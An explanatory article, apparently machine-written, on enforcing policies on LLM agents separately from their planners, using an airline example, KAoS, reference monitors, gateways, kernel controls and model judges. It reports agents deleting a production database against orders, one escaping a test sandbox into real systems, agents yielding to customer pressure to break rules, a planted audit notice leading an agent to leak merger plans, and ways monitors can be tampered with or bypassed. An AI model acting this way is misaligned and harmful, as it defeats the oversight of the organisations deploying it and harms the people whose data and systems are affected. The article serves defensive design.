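# Separating Policy Enforcement from Planning in Agent Architectures

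## Policies and plans, and why they are kept apart

An agent is a program or robot that chooses and carries out actions towards a goal with some independence from people. Examples include a program that answers an airline's customers and changes their bookings, and a robot that finds its own way round a warehouse. Agents usually work from a plan, an ordered or branching set of steps that should lead to the goal. The planner is the part of the agent that makes and revises plans. In an agent built on a large language model, the planner is usually the model. It reads the request, works out what to do next and issues tool calls, which are requests to run an outside function, such as sending an email or changing a database record.

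People who hand work to an agent also want limits on what it may do. They can write those limits into the agent's code or instructions and rely on the planner to respect them, or they can separate policy enforcement from planning. With separation, the agent plans as it likes, while a mechanism that does not depend on its reasoning checks each action against the limits and blocks any that breaks them. This approach began in computer network management. *Policy-Based Governance of Complex Distributed Systems* (Bradshaw, Uszok and Montanari) traces it to research of the late 1980s and early 1990s on large systems whose behaviour had to change while they were running. By the early 2000s researchers were applying it to software agents, and in 2025 and 2026 developers have put similar mechanisms around language models.

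### What counts as a policy

In a 2004 book chapter, *Making Agents Acceptable to People*, Jeffrey Bradshaw and colleagues wrote that policy management is related to planning but is a separate job, and that the mechanisms that enforce policies should be more or less independent of the ones that plan. The chapter is about what people would need before they trusted software agents with real work. Bradshaw's group at the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition had built KAoS, a set of services for writing policies and enforcing them on such agents.

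The group defined "policy" much more narrowly than in everyday use, as an enforceable, well-specified constraint on a machine-executable action that a subject performs in a given situation.

A constraint is enforceable if some system can prevent the action, require it or at least observe it. An airline can block an agent from cancelling a booking, because cancellations go through its booking system, but it cannot block the agent from considering a cancellation. A constraint is well-specified if its wording settles whether an action complies. *From Alignment to Access Control* (Baracaldo, 2026) contrasts a list of forbidden words, which a simple program can apply with the same result every time, with the instruction to prevent hateful speech, which needs a trained classifier that will sometimes err. A policy is a constraint in that it narrows the range of acceptable actions and leaves the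 agent to choose among those that remain.

A policy constrains machine-executable actions, such as cancellations, payments and messages. Someone must turn an outcome such as "no customer should be out of pocket" into rules about particular actions before it can serve as a policy. The subject is whoever performs the action, and may be one agent, every agent that a contractor supplies, or a human employee. The situation is the set of conditions under which the constraint applies, so the same cancellation can be acceptable before the first flight leaves and forbidden afterwards.

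Each clause of a policy is a rule, and a person or body entitled to set rules is a stakeholder, such as the agent's owner, its user, a regulator, or the owner of a database the agent is trying to change. The two basic kinds of rule are authorizations, which permit or forbid an action, and obligations, which require one, usually when some condition arises. In the later survey, Bradshaw and colleagues add the waiver, which releases someone from an obligation.

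Other fields use "policy" differently, and the most confusing case is reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a system learns from rewards. There, a policy is the learned rule the system uses to choose its actions, whereas in the 2004 sense it is a limit on the agent's actions, set from outside the agent.

Bradshaw's group also distinguished "Big P" Policy, the broad guidance that governments and organisations issue for people to interpret, from "little p" policy, the specific kind that a machine can enforce. Baracaldo draws the same line for present-day systems when she sets aside regulations such as the EU's data-protection law, because no machine can currently enforce them directly and somebody has to break them down into smaller requirements first. That translation is a human judgement, and an enforcement mechanism will apply a bad translation too.

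### Roadmaps and rules of the road

In the 2004 account, planning is deliberative, meaning that a planner reasons at length about how a whole set of activities serves a complex goal. Policy mechanisms tend to be reactive, responding only when an event occurs, typically an attempt at some action, though some rules depend on a long history of earlier actions or on actions still to come. This reactivity is part of their appeal, because a mechanism that has little to work out is easier to build correctly and to inspect.

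Plans and policies also have different authors. A plan is one roadmap for a coherent set of objectives, while a body of policy accumulates from several stakeholders, who may never have met and need not share any goal. This difference probably justifies separate enforcement more than any other contrast in the chapter. If one component both pursues the customer's goal and enforces the payment company's rule, it settles every conflict between the two, and its whole design favours the goal.

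The chapter also describes plans as strategic and comprehensive, and policies as tactical and piecemeal. A plan is flawed if it leaves out a necessary step, but a set of policies covers only the few actions that somebody was worried about and leaves everything else open.

Policies are like traffic rules, and plans are like routes. Stop signs, speed limits and lane markings coordinate drivers and reduce accidents, and they apply to every driver whatever the destination, but they don't specify a route. A driver can obey every sign and still end up in the wrong city, or follow an excellent route and still run a red light. The comparison is loose in one respect. A stop sign works only if drivers decide to comply, so it is closer to an instruction in a language model's prompt than to an independent mechanism. A level crossing barrier, which physically blocks cars, is a better comparison for the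 separation described here.

### An airline service agent

In a hypothetical case, an airline runs a language-model agent that chats with customers and can look up, change and cancel bookings and issue refunds. A customer bought a return ticket from Lisbon to Toronto, flew out last week, and now wants to cancel the booking and have the money sent to a new card. Three stakeholders have set rules. The airline forbids cancelling a booking once the customer has flown any flight on it. The customer must consent to any change. The payment company requires refunds to go to the original card.

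The agent's first plan is to look up the booking, work out the refund, ask the customer to confirm, cancel, and refund the customer's new card. When it tries to cancel, the enforcement point, which holds each proposed action until it has been checked, holds the request. The checker, which compares the action with the policy, finds that the customer has already flown to Toronto, so the enforcement point blocks the cancellation. The agent then finds a cheaper return flight that leaves two days later and offers that instead. The customer agrees, and the change goes through. The agent tries to refund the fare difference to the new card, but the enforcement point blocks that too, so the agent refunds the original card.

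| Element | Plan or policy | Who decides it |
|---|---|---|
| Look up the booking before discussing options | Plan | Agent |
| Offer a cheaper return flight when cancellation fails | Plan | Agent |
| When and how to ask for consent | Plan | Agent |
| No cancellation after a flown flight | Policy (authorization) | Airline |
| No change without consent | Policy (authorization) | Customer |
| No refund except to the original card | Policy (authorization) | Payment company |

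In most cases, a constraint belongs in policy if it would still hold when the agent did the task in a completely different way. The test is useful for consent, which appears on both sides of the table. The customer's agreement is a policy requirement, while the agent decides when and how to ask for it. The payment company's rule uses the word "requires", but it is an authorization because it limits where a refund may go and does not oblige anyone to pay one. If the airline also promised to pay every refund within seven business days, that would be an obligation, and blocking actions could not ensure that the money was paid.

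The rules in the constructed case are modelled on *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025), a set of simulated customer-service tasks in which an agent must serve a user while following a written company policy. Under the airline policy, the agent may not cancel a booking if the customer has flown any part of it, must get an explicit "yes" before changing the database, and must send the refund for a cancelled booking to the original payment methods. All of these rules belong to the airline in the benchmark, but the constructed case assigns one to a payment company so that the rules have different owners. The benchmark's policy document also warns the agent that the booking interface does not check the cancellation rules, so the agent must check them itself, which makes the planner the only safeguard for those rules.

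The way a rule is written can change what is left to the plan and what is fixed by policy. *Soteria* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026), a system that checks an agent's plans in advance and its actions as they happen, formalises the flown-flight rule as a condition on the sequence of tool calls. Before any cancellation, an earlier call must have looked up the same reservation's flown status and found nothing flown, so the lookup becomes a compulsory step of the plan. For the same benchmark, Zhang, Kweon and Han (2026), in *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?*, built a checker that reads the database itself, which leaves the agent free to skip the lookup. They had to drop the flown-flight rule for cancellations because some of the benchmark's own reference solutions, in an older revision of the tasks, broke it.

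### Why the mechanism should be independent

Many developers put the rules in the agent's prompt and rely on the model to obey them. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) reports this arrangement in 5 of 14 policy layers in production products but in none of 13 academic proposals, 7 of which use a separate engine that applies the rules without calling the model. Baracaldo calls the prompt method "Pretty Please" enforcement. Her leading example is a coding agent that deleted a production database after its user had clearly told it to make no changes.

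The case for independence has several steps, and each rests on an assumption of its own.

The planner may be wrong. He and colleagues illustrate this with a plan for cancelling a reservation: look up the booking, work out how many hours have passed since the customer made it, cancel if the answer is 24 or fewer, and otherwise decline. The plan omits the check for flights already flown. Mistakes of this general kind are common in tests. Im (2026), in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, recorded every database change that agents made in 2,160 simulated conversations from the airline and retail parts of τ²-bench. In 11.1% of conversations without any safeguard, agents changed the database when the task called for no change. The rate was 19.3% for the airline and 0.8% for retail, so the size of the problem depends heavily on the rules and the tools.

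This step assumes that the checker does not repeat the planner's mistake. The checker needs the right rule and the facts that decide the case, which the planner sometimes lacks. Wu and Gong (2026), in *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents*, describe a user who asks an assistant to share an onboarding folder with a new engineer. One file in it is a headcount-planning document that only personnel staff and managers may see, but nothing visible to the model shows this. Each of five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, broke the hidden rule in 54 to 59 of 60 such risky cases. Better reasoning would help little, because the deciding fact is missing. Wu and Gong's checker, which had access to the organisation's records, judged 93.0% of actions correctly, compared with 68.8% for one that looked only at content. Without those records, it loses its advantage.

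The language model that carries out a sound plan may also depart from it, so He and colleagues check every tool call even when they have proved the plan correct before execution. In one version of their experiment, Zhang and colleagues blocked a forbidden change once, told the agent the rule and the reason, and let the change through if the agent sent the identical request again. The agent, running on Alibaba's model Qwen3-235B, received 30 such notices in 100 conversations. It repeated the request nine times, and eight of those requests went through and broke the rule. In one case the agent gave way to pressure from the simulated customer, who claimed that a member of staff had already promised the cancellation, and went ahead "as a goodwill gesture". An outsider can apply the same pressure deliberately by planting instructions in text that the agent reads.

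This approach assumes that every route to the forbidden effect passes through the enforcement point. If the airline's agent also holds a password to the refund database, it can bypass the checker on the refund tool.

The agent may belong to someone else, or be badly built. A customer might send a personal assistant program to deal with the airline, and the airline will never see its code or its prompt. The payment company won't see those even for the airline's own agent. For this reason Bradshaw and colleagues list two typical features of policy enforcement. It works without the consent, or even the awareness, of the software it governs, and wherever possible it acts in advance, to prevent harm by buggy, poorly designed or malicious components. They contrast this with research on norms, in which agents decide for themselves whether to adopt a rule. Enforcement of this kind assumes that the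 stakeholder controls something the agent needs, such as the airline's booking system or the payment company's card network. A regulator often controls neither, and must get one of those companies to enforce the rule.

Finally, people must be able to change the rules without rewriting the agent. Suppose the payment company decides to allow refunds to a replacement card when the original has expired. If a separate mechanism enforces the rules, somebody edits one clause, whereas rules inside the planner require editing the prompt or code of every agent that issues refunds, or retraining the model, and then testing whether the agent still behaves correctly. Zhang and colleagues installed their checker by replacing a single function at the point where the benchmark runs tool calls, without changing the agent.

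That convenience depends on the new rule involving only actions and facts the mechanism already handles. For example, a rule about expired cards needs a record of expiry dates. It also depends on someone testing the edit, since an easy edit can easily break a rule. When Zhang and colleagues had a language model compile the airline's policy document into rules from scratch, the result blocked 10 of the 49 database changes in the benchmark's correct solutions.

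The argument from bad planning weakens as planners make fewer mistakes. One of the agents that Zhang et al. tested attempted a forbidden change in only 7 of 200 conversations, and the checker made no significant difference to its results. But a better planner does not give the payment company more control over an agent it did not build, or remove the work of updating fifty prompts when a rule changes. Enforcement can also be independent when the planner knows the rules. He et al. use the same specifications to verify plans and to check actions, so a constraint can shape the plan, but the guarantee does not depend on the planner following it.

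Bradshaw's group warned in 2004 that policy mechanisms alone cannot prevent every unwanted event, and the recent experiments support this. With Qwen3-235B as the agent, the checker that Zhang and colleagues built cut executed rule violations from 26 to none over 100 conversations, and the share of tasks completed correctly rose from 39% to 54%. But 35 of the conversations still included a database change that did not belong in the correct solution, such as a booking on the wrong flight. In the constructed airline case, the agent could persuade the customer to take a needlessly expensive return flight without breaking any rule.

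The enforcement mechanism itself can also fail. Im tested three safeguards. One checked the evidence before a database change, another sent rejected changes back to the agent for repair, and a third stopped the conversation and passed it to a human. They did not significantly reduce forbidden changes. In the conversations that Im traced, the safeguards rejected valid requests because the summary of evidence they used left out the order's status and the customer's proof of identity.

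## Where an action is intercepted

Im's safeguards went wrong at the step where the evidence is prepared, which is one of several between an agent's request and its effect. An error at any of these steps can let a forbidden action through or stop a permitted one.

### From request to effect

When the airline's customer asks to cancel, the model produces structured text that names the cancellation function and gives the booking reference. The booking has not changed yet, because a language model only produces text. The software around the model, called the harness, reads the text and would normally run the function. With separate enforcement, the request instead goes to the enforcement point and waits there.

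The enforcement point then has to describe the action in the policy's terms. The request contains a function name and a reference number, but the airline's rule is about flown flights and the customer's rule is about consent, so the description needs facts that the request lacks. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) lists what a full description would contain: the chain of people and programs on whose authority the agent is acting, the operation, its target and arguments, the limits of the task, the state of the session, and the provenance, meaning the record of which earlier inputs may have influenced the action. In the paper's example, a user asks for the cheapest flight to Tokyo and a subordinate agent tries to charge $847 to the user's card. The request includes the amount and the card but not the task's $1,500 limit, so a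 checker that received only the request could not apply that limit.

Next, the enforcement point sends the description to the checker, which refuses because the customer has already flown. The enforcement point drops the request and tells the model why. If the customer had not yet flown and had agreed to cancel, the enforcement point would have passed the request to the booking system and returned the result.

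Some systems evaluate actions only after they have happened. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes a prospective engine, which evaluates each action before the call, from a retrospective one, which evaluates the logs later. If the airline used only a retrospective engine, it might learn on Monday that its agent had wrongly cancelled a booking on Sunday. Finding out a day later may be good enough for a refund the airline can reclaim, but it is too late if the airline has already resold the seat. A prospective engine also produces a log, so developers can still review actions afterwards.

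Even with a prospective check, facts can change between the verdict and the effect. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) describes an agent with permission to buy one item that hands the job to two other agents, each with permission to buy one. Each stays within its limit, but together they buy two. Zhou and Zhang propose checking the remaining allowance and reserving it in a single indivisible step. The airline would need the same step if two of its agents could handle the same refund.

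### The reference monitor

The classic account of a mechanism like this comes from the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer but worried that a hostile user could write a program that took control of the operating system. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) proposed a reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what the program's user may do. The list can be a grid with a row for each user or program, a column for each resource, and the permitted operations in the cells.

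Anderson required the mechanism to be tamper-proof, always invoked, and small enough to analyse and test completely. Anderson used the Honeywell 635 computer and its operating system, GCOS III, to show how a system can fail these requirements. The hardware kept each user's program inside its own area of memory, but programs called the operating system to read or write files, and most of the operating system ran with that memory check switched off. The check was therefore not always invoked. Treating the operating system itself as the monitor would not have solved the problem, because it had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, far too many to test completely. Several teams had also broken into it, so it was not tamper-proof either.

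**Always invoked.** Every action the policy covers must pass through the enforcement point, a requirement security engineers call complete mediation. Somebody has to list every route by which the agent could cancel a booking and either put a check on it or close it. Anderson added that any programs exempt from the check become part of the security mechanism and must meet the other two requirements. For example, if the agent can start an old reporting script that can write to the booking database, the airline must protect and test that script as carefully as the checker, or remove either the script's write access or the agent's permission to start it.

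For the same reason, the agent must not hold credentials that the resource accepts directly. Zhou and Zhang describe designs that keep service credentials with an intermediary. In one, the user approves a description of a specific operation, and a custodian holding the credentials checks the approval and carries out the matching operation itself.

Actions can also be intercepted at the network. In *Stop watching what AI agents say and start watching what they do*, a September 2026 interview in Help Net Security, Ariel Assaraf, chief executive of the software company Coralogix, discusses an agent running on Google's Gemini that was supposed to stay inside a controlled cybersecurity test. A configuration error gave it internet access, and it entered three real systems before it identified the mistake and stopped. Assaraf blames missing controls outside the model, including network isolation,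 a list of allowed targets and narrowly limited credentials.

The checker must be **tamper-proof**, which is harder to ensure for agents that write and run code, since they can in principle change the environment they run in, as *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* notes. The agent therefore needs to run without permission to edit the checker, the rules, or the software that carries requests to the tools. The guarantees of *Agenra* (2026), a monitor for tool calls, likewise hold only if the agent cannot modify the monitor or the path that calls take.

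Agenra checks calls with a core small enough to verify, written in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check proofs about a program. *Tether* (2026), a monitor for agents that work in a command-line terminal, also uses Lean and compiles its verified policy directly into the running monitor. Even with these proofs, Agenra's developers have to trust the compiler, and whoever installs Agenra must correctly describe what each tool does and which sources are reliable. If a company directory returns the wrong address, the monitor will still apply its rule correctly to that address.

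Many production systems instead use a second language model to review proposed commands. That can catch mistakes, but nobody can test a large language model completely, so it does not meet Anderson's third requirement.

### How KAoS did it

Anderson thought there was little chance of securing a system by adding protection after it was built. Bradshaw's group had to do something close to that with KAoS, because it wanted to govern agents that other people had already written. The group put policy support into the platforms the agents ran on.

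*KAoS Policy and Domain Services* (Uszok, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2003) describes four main parts, including a directory service and domain managers. The directory service stores the policies and formal definitions of the agents, actions and places they mention. Domain managers look after domains, which are groups of people and agents such as an organisation or a temporary team. They decide whether an agent may join, settle conflicts between policies before they take effect, and notify the guards when something changes. They store their data in the directory service, so one manager can serve several domains and several can share a large one. *Representation and Reasoning for DAML-Based Policy and Domain Services* (Bradshaw, Uszok and colleagues, 2003) describes a revised design in which the directory service takes over the domain managers' work.

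Each guard is responsible for one computing environment, such as a Java virtual machine, and every agent running in it. When a new policy arrives, the guard identifies the types of action it controls and passes it to an enforcer that handles them, first creating one from a registry if necessary. The enforcer is the enforcement point, and it usually does the checker's job too, because it keeps its own copy of the policies. It can ask the directory service for a verdict, but the designers preferred local checks because they are faster and still work when the connection fails. The slow analysis of policies happens before any agent acts, so guards and enforcers can stay simple.

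How an action is intercepted depends on the platform, so developers had to write new enforcers for new kinds of action. KAoS supplied the common code in a class called `GenericEnforcer` and left the developer two methods to write. `getControlledActionClasses` returns the types of action that the enforcer handles, and `initEnforcer` installs the mechanism that intercepts them, such as a message filter. When this mechanism catches an action, it calls `isActionAuthorized`, which KAoS provides, with the agent's identity, the type of action, and a list of the action's properties, such as its destination. The developer's code then allows or blocks the action according to the result. If the enforcer cannot supply a property, KAoS assumes a value that would lead to a refusal.

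For the airline, a developer would register "cancel booking" as the action type, put a filter on the connection to the booking system, and write code that turns a cancellation message into a list of properties. Most of the difficulty is in the last step, because the developer has to understand both the message format and the policy vocabulary.

The registry also limited the rules administrators could write. The KAoS policy editor offered only types of action that had an enforcer, so nobody could adopt a rule that the system could not apply.

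The most powerful of KAoS's three kinds of enforcement mechanism were built into the execution environment (the operating system or virtual machine) and governed every program there, regardless of how it was written. One such environment, the Aroma virtual machine, could limit the amount and rate of an agent's processor, disk and network use, which stopped that agent from starving others of resources.

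Other mechanisms extended an agent platform and needed a little cooperation from developers. On the CoABS Grid, a platform for military agents, developers replaced one reference in their code with a KAoS version, and policy then governed their agents. Agents that kept the default reference could still run but typically received very few permissions. A company today could create the same incentive by granting useful access only to agents that connect through its enforcement point.

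Obligations needed another mechanism because blocking cannot enforce them. If a policy required an agent to report its status every five minutes, a monitor watched for the reports and, when one did not arrive, tried to fix the problem or cut the agent's permissions. In the revised design, Bradshaw and colleagues added enablers, which could query the agent's status and send the report on its behalf.

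Every KAoS policy also recorded where it should be enforced. Access rules usually belong at the resource, but an administrator may not control it. In one example, Arabello, a fictional country in a military coalition, forbids its agents to send unencrypted messages to outsiders. Its administrators do not run the outsiders' computers, so they set the policy to be enforced on the sender's side.

### Four places to put the check

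Developers of language-model agents face the same choice of site. The table applies four common placements to the airline's cancellation.

| Placement | Information available | Information missing | Who is bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's own process | Conversation, plan, full request | What the tool does after it starts | Agents built with that harness |
| Gateway in front of tools | Tool name, booking reference, agent's identity | Conversation, unless the harness forwards it; actions by other routes | Every agent that must use the gateway |
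| Operating system | Programs started, files opened, network connections | Whether a message to the booking system is a lookup or a cancellation | Every program the control covers on that machine |
| Booking system | The booking's true state and the exact change | Why the agent is asking, and often for whom | Everyone who uses the booking system, including staff |

Surapani and colleagues compare six placements and find a consistent trade-off. A check close to the model has rich information about the task but weak control, because an action may never reach it. Moving the check towards the resource strengthens control but loses some of that information.

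Intercepting an action **inside the agent's process** takes the least work. Zhang and colleagues did this by replacing one function in the τ²-bench software. This placement suits the consent rule because the harness has the conversation in which the customer said yes or no. But the check binds only the agents that include it, so it won't work for the payment company.

**At a gateway.** A gateway is a separate program that carries requests between the harness and the tools. *Rethinking Agent Security as a Networking Problem* (2026) proposes placing a gateway beside each agent or in front of protected data, so that one set of policies covers agents built on different models and frameworks without changing the agents. A gateway can enforce policy on an agent only if the agent has no other way to reach the tools, and *Agent Operating Systems (AOS)* (2026) notes the same limit in its own gateway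 design. The remedy is to withhold credentials from the agent and close its other network connections.

*guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and U, 2026) lists 15 routes by which an agent's decision can turn into an effect, and works out which of them each of eight arrangements would check. A basic gateway was guaranteed to check only one, a call to a tool server over HTTP. Routing local tool connections through the gateway raised that to three. Five of the 15 could be checked only by a control in the operating system. The experiments tested only four of the routes, so the results for the rest come from analysis of the designs. Most of these routes may not exist for an airline agent that can only call five tools on a remote server. They matter much more for a coding agent, which can run its own programs.

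Coralogix runs a check like this between its agents and their tools. Assaraf told Help Net Security that it evaluates every proposed action against the agent's identity, the target, the environment, the sensitivity of the data and the agent's current authorization. Agents never receive unrestricted credentials. The check may allow a read-only query of production data automatically, require a person's approval for a change, or block a destructive action outright. The company tests it with planted instructions and repeated attempts at the same forbidden outcome. A test passes only if no external change occurred and the block left a complete record.

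Assaraf also says that requiring approval for every action on production systems made agents nearly useless during incidents, because they couldn't do basic diagnosis. This is a vendor's account of its own system, and it includes no failure rates. Other gateways work similarly. Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit, which Toyoda and colleagues used in their tests, applies fixed rules to every tool call and also scans tool definitions.

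**In the operating system.** All programs depend on the operating system's core, the kernel, to open files, start other programs and use the network, so a check there covers many actions. Because the kernel handles low-level operations, the check could stop a program from deleting files but could not determine whether the customer had authorized an email.

*ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a control of this kind for Linux. A privileged program loads the enforcement engine and the main rules before the agent starts, and the agent cannot change either. The engine, roughly 1,800 lines of code, attaches labels to programs, files and network connections and passes them along as data moves, so a rule can depend on earlier events. For example, one rule forbids an agent to commit code unless the tests have passed since its last edit. A rule can block an operation before it happens,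 terminate the program responsible, or only notify the agent. Each rule includes a written reason, which the agent receives when the rule applies. Agents can add rules for themselves while they work, but they cannot weaken the ones they started with.

Zheng and colleagues compared ActPlane with four alternatives on 190 traces, which are recordings of an agent's work. They took 38 rules from the instruction files of 15 coding projects and, for each rule, produced two traces that followed it and three that broke it. They replayed each trace and let the agent continue for up to five more steps. They counted a result as correct if the agent went back to following the rule after breaking it, or if it finished permitted work without wrongful interference.

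| System | What it does | Compliance rate |
|---|---|---|
| ActPlane | Kernel rules, with reasons sent to the agent | 75.8% |
| ActPlane without reasons | Same kernel engine, generic refusals | 53.7% |
| FIDES | Tracks data between tool calls | 48.9% |
| Prompt filter | A language model allows or blocks each call | 48.4% |
| Tool patterns | Fixed text patterns matched against calls | 45.3% |

When refusals came without reasons, the kernel engine beat the best alternative by only about five percentage points. Explaining the refusals added another 22 points, so in this test placement mattered less than what the agent learned when it was refused. The ranking held when the researchers repeated the experiment with a different model. But they tested only rules that the operating system can enforce, which favours ActPlane. By their count, such rules make up 45% of the policies in 64 projects' instruction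 files. A language model also judged the outcomes, although the researchers checked a sample by hand and agreed with it every time.

ActPlane caused little slowdown, adding 1.9% to the running time of a replayed agent session and less than 8.4% to the much heavier job of compiling Linux.

In a separate test on 361 safety tasks, agents without any enforcement behaved unsafely in 106, and ActPlane stopped the unsafe operation in 78 of those. It also intervened in 16% of the tasks in which the agent had behaved safely without it. Some of the 28 failures were changes inside another service, such as a database. ActPlane's checks in the kernel did not cover changes of this kind, which include the airline's cancellation.

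Two other designs try to recover more meaning at this level. *Tether* traces the low-level operations that a command performs in an isolated layer, intercepts its network requests, and translates both into a few abstract actions such as "read", "copy" and "upload". *Kairos* (2026) monitors everything that enters and leaves the agent's isolated environment. It can hold an outgoing effect and validate it just before it becomes final, which leaves more time to establish whether the action is legitimate. If it refuses the action, it must notify the agent, which will otherwise continue as though the action had succeeded.

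**In the resource itself.** If the booking system refuses to cancel any booking with a flown flight, the rule applies to the agent, the airline's staff and any customer's personal assistant program, however the request arrives. The booking system also has the true record of what the customer has flown. τ²-bench leaves this check out of its booking interface, so its agent must apply the cancellation rules itself.

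But a resource can often identify only the owner of the credential sent with a request. Surapani and colleagues make this point about the large cloud providers' permission systems, which can limit an agent to certain categories of tool but do not record which user's task justifies a particular call. The booking system cannot confirm that the customer said yes unless another component passes that on.

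The airline will therefore probably need enforcement in several places, with the flown-flight rule in the booking system, the consent rule in the harness or at a gateway that receives the conversation, and the payment company's rule in its own refund service. Restrictions can get lost between them. Zhou and Zhang give the example of a user who permits an agent to send one summary to Alice. The system records this correctly, then issues the agent a credential that permits sending mail to any recipient. The mail service would accept the credential as valid and deliver the summary to Bob.

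Zhou and Zhang express the requirement as a formula:

α(E(M(P))) ⊆ ⟦P⟧

P is the policy that people approved, and M(P) is the set of credentials and checks that implement it. E(M(P)) is the set of effects those controls allow. The function α translates those effects into the policy's vocabulary, and ⟦P⟧ is the set of effects the policy permits. The formula requires that the policy permit every effect the controls allow. The controls can be stricter than the policy, which blocks useful work but does not violate the policy.

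The airline would fail this condition if it gave its agent a credential for "refunds" and relied on that credential to enforce the payment company's rule. That credential would allow a refund to the customer's new card, which the policy forbids. To meet the condition, the airline must either issue a credential that names the original card or have the refund service look up that card and compare it with the requested one before paying.

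## How the checker reaches a verdict

A refund service can compare two card numbers with one line of code and get the same answer every time. Checking the customer's consent is harder because a person or program must judge whether a reply such as "fine, do whatever you have to" counts as agreement to this particular change.

Developers can apply a constraint to a language-model agent in three ways. They can state it in the agent's prompt, have a second model judge each proposed action, or write a deterministic rule, which always gives the same verdict on the same facts.

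| Method | Input | Guarantee | Typical errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction in the prompt | Policy text, plus everything else in the agent's context | None | The agent overlooks the rule, misapplies it, or gives way to pressure or planted text |
| Model judge | Proposed action, policy text, usually the conversation | Each intercepted action gets a verdict, which may be wrong | Missed violations, false alarms, verdicts that vary |
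| Deterministic rule | Recorded facts about the action, the user and earlier events | No intercepted action runs if the rule forbids it on those facts | Wrong or missing facts, a badly written rule, terms too vague to define |

### Instructions and the case for judgement

An instruction is the easiest of the three to write, and a strong model follows most instructions. In *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026) ran agents built on Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro through 600 τ²-bench airline conversations. The agents had the airline's policy in their prompts, and a separate checker stood between them and the booking system. The checker found nothing to block in 532 of the conversations.

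A capable model can also handle cases that nobody foresaw. Suppose a relative writes that the traveller has died in Toronto and asks the airline to cancel the return flight. A fixed flown-flight rule would refuse the cancellation, but a good model could recognise that the airline would want an exception. Other policies have no precise definition. Baracaldo's example is preventing sycophancy, the tendency of models to flatter and agree with their users. No deterministic method can enforce that policy, so she accepts a fallible one as the best available.

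A model that can recognise a genuine exception can also be persuaded to accept a false one, or it can ignore an instruction. The τ²-bench policy requires agents to make only one tool call at a time, but neither the benchmark's scoring nor the checker in that experiment enforced this. Without the checker, agents broke this rule in 34.5% of the airline turns in which they called tools, and in 20.6% of the retail ones.

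Attackers make the problem worse. In another test, Palumbo and colleagues asked an agent built on GPT-4.1-mini, a small model from 2025, to summarise a document about a company. The document contained a fake compliance audit notice stating that the head of security had approved sending secret merger plans to an outside address. The agent had instructions in its prompt not to leak data, but it sent the plans in all five trials. Five trials of one attack on a small model can't establish a general failure rate, but they show that the instructions didn't stop this attack. Baracaldo still recommends putting the policy in the prompt because it helps the model choose suitable plans, but she objects to treating that as enforcement.

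### A second model as judge

A judge can interpret language as the agent does, but it has a separate job and no customer to please. In November 2026 Help Net Security's *Google’s semantic governance policies can block an AI agent’s tool call* reported on a commercial version, which Google offers as a preview. An administrator writes constraints in plain English for an agent or for one of its tools. Google Cloud's *Semantic governance overview* explains what happens next:

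1. The agent's model proposes a tool call, and a gateway intercepts the response before it reaches the agent.
2. The gateway sends the proposed call, the constraints and the chat history to a policy engine.
3. A language model in the engine checks whether the call matches what the user asked for, and whether it complies with the constraints.
4. If the call passes both checks, the response goes on to the agent unchanged. Otherwise the engine replaces the call with a denial message.

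One of Google's sample constraints forbids automatic refunds above $75, so the engine would reject one for an $89 order. In another example, a finance team's agent may send unreleased quarterly results only to company addresses. The judge allows an email to the controller and denies one to an outside investor. The agent then opens a planning document containing hidden instructions to delete some draft forecasts. No rule covers those drafts, but the judge denies the deletion because the user never asked for it. The strongest argument for a model judge is that it can check the user's intent without a list of forbidden actions.

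"Because verdicts come from an LLM, which is probabilistic, they may vary," Google engineer Deepti Sehrawat wrote. She recommends using the policies alongside other controls and trying them first in dry-run mode, in which the engine logs its verdicts but blocks nothing. The judge decides from the conversation, the agent's instructions and the policies, so the administrator has to put facts such as the earnings date into those instructions. The engine does not evaluate streamed responses, which a model sends piece by piece.

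For the airline, such a judge could weigh up "fine, do whatever you have to". It would be a poor way to enforce the $75 limit or the payment company's rule, which only requires comparing two card numbers. In a sample log entry from Google Cloud's *Configure semantic governance policies*, the judge uses 1,859 tokens (the chunks of text providers use to meter language models) to approve one refund, partly because the order number has the right length. Baracaldo advises using a deterministic mechanism whenever the policy is precise enough for one.

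Judges can pass conversations that break the rules and fail ones that follow them. Im had a model review finished τ²-bench conversations. When it judged a conversation twice, it gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time, but it passed 10 or 11 of the 11 conversations in which human reviewers confirmed a forbidden database change. In one of them, the agent cancelled a booking against the rules and the conversation ended politely. A stronger judge passed six of the 11. Given the policy document, it caught all 11 but failed most of the conversations that the agent had handled correctly.

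Im's simple rule-based check also caught all 11, but it determined whether each task called for a change by using the benchmark's answer key, which an airline doesn't have. Im's judges also had to assess whole conversations, which is probably harder than answering one narrow question about one tool call.

*PROBE* (2026) found that a judge was much too strict. It labelled 77% of 207 instances as violations, while human reviewers labelled 20%. It raised 121 false alarms and missed only four violations, so about three in four of its violation labels were wrong. The researchers were training an auditor, a model that tries to provoke agents into breaking rules. During training, the number of unconfirmed database changes that the judge reported rose from 133 to 302, but a deterministic check verified none of them. The auditor had become better at triggering the judge's mistakes. A persistent attacker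 might learn to make the judge miss real violations instead.

### FORGE: rules over a record of events

Palumbo and colleagues used FORGE as the checker in their experiments. FORGE is a monitor that applies deterministic rules to both an action and the history behind it. Sending an email is usually harmless, so a rule about leaks has to depend on what the agent read before writing it.

FORGE records every message, tool call and tool result as an event in a graph. It draws an edge from one event to a later one whenever the first may have influenced the second. A tool's result depends on the call that produced it. FORGE treats the model as a black box, so a message from the model depends on every message in the history that the model received. Following the edges backwards from a proposed action gives its provenance.

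A graph is more useful than a simple log when several agents work at once. If one agent reads a poisoned document, the monitor should not treat another agent as affected if that agent received nothing from the first.

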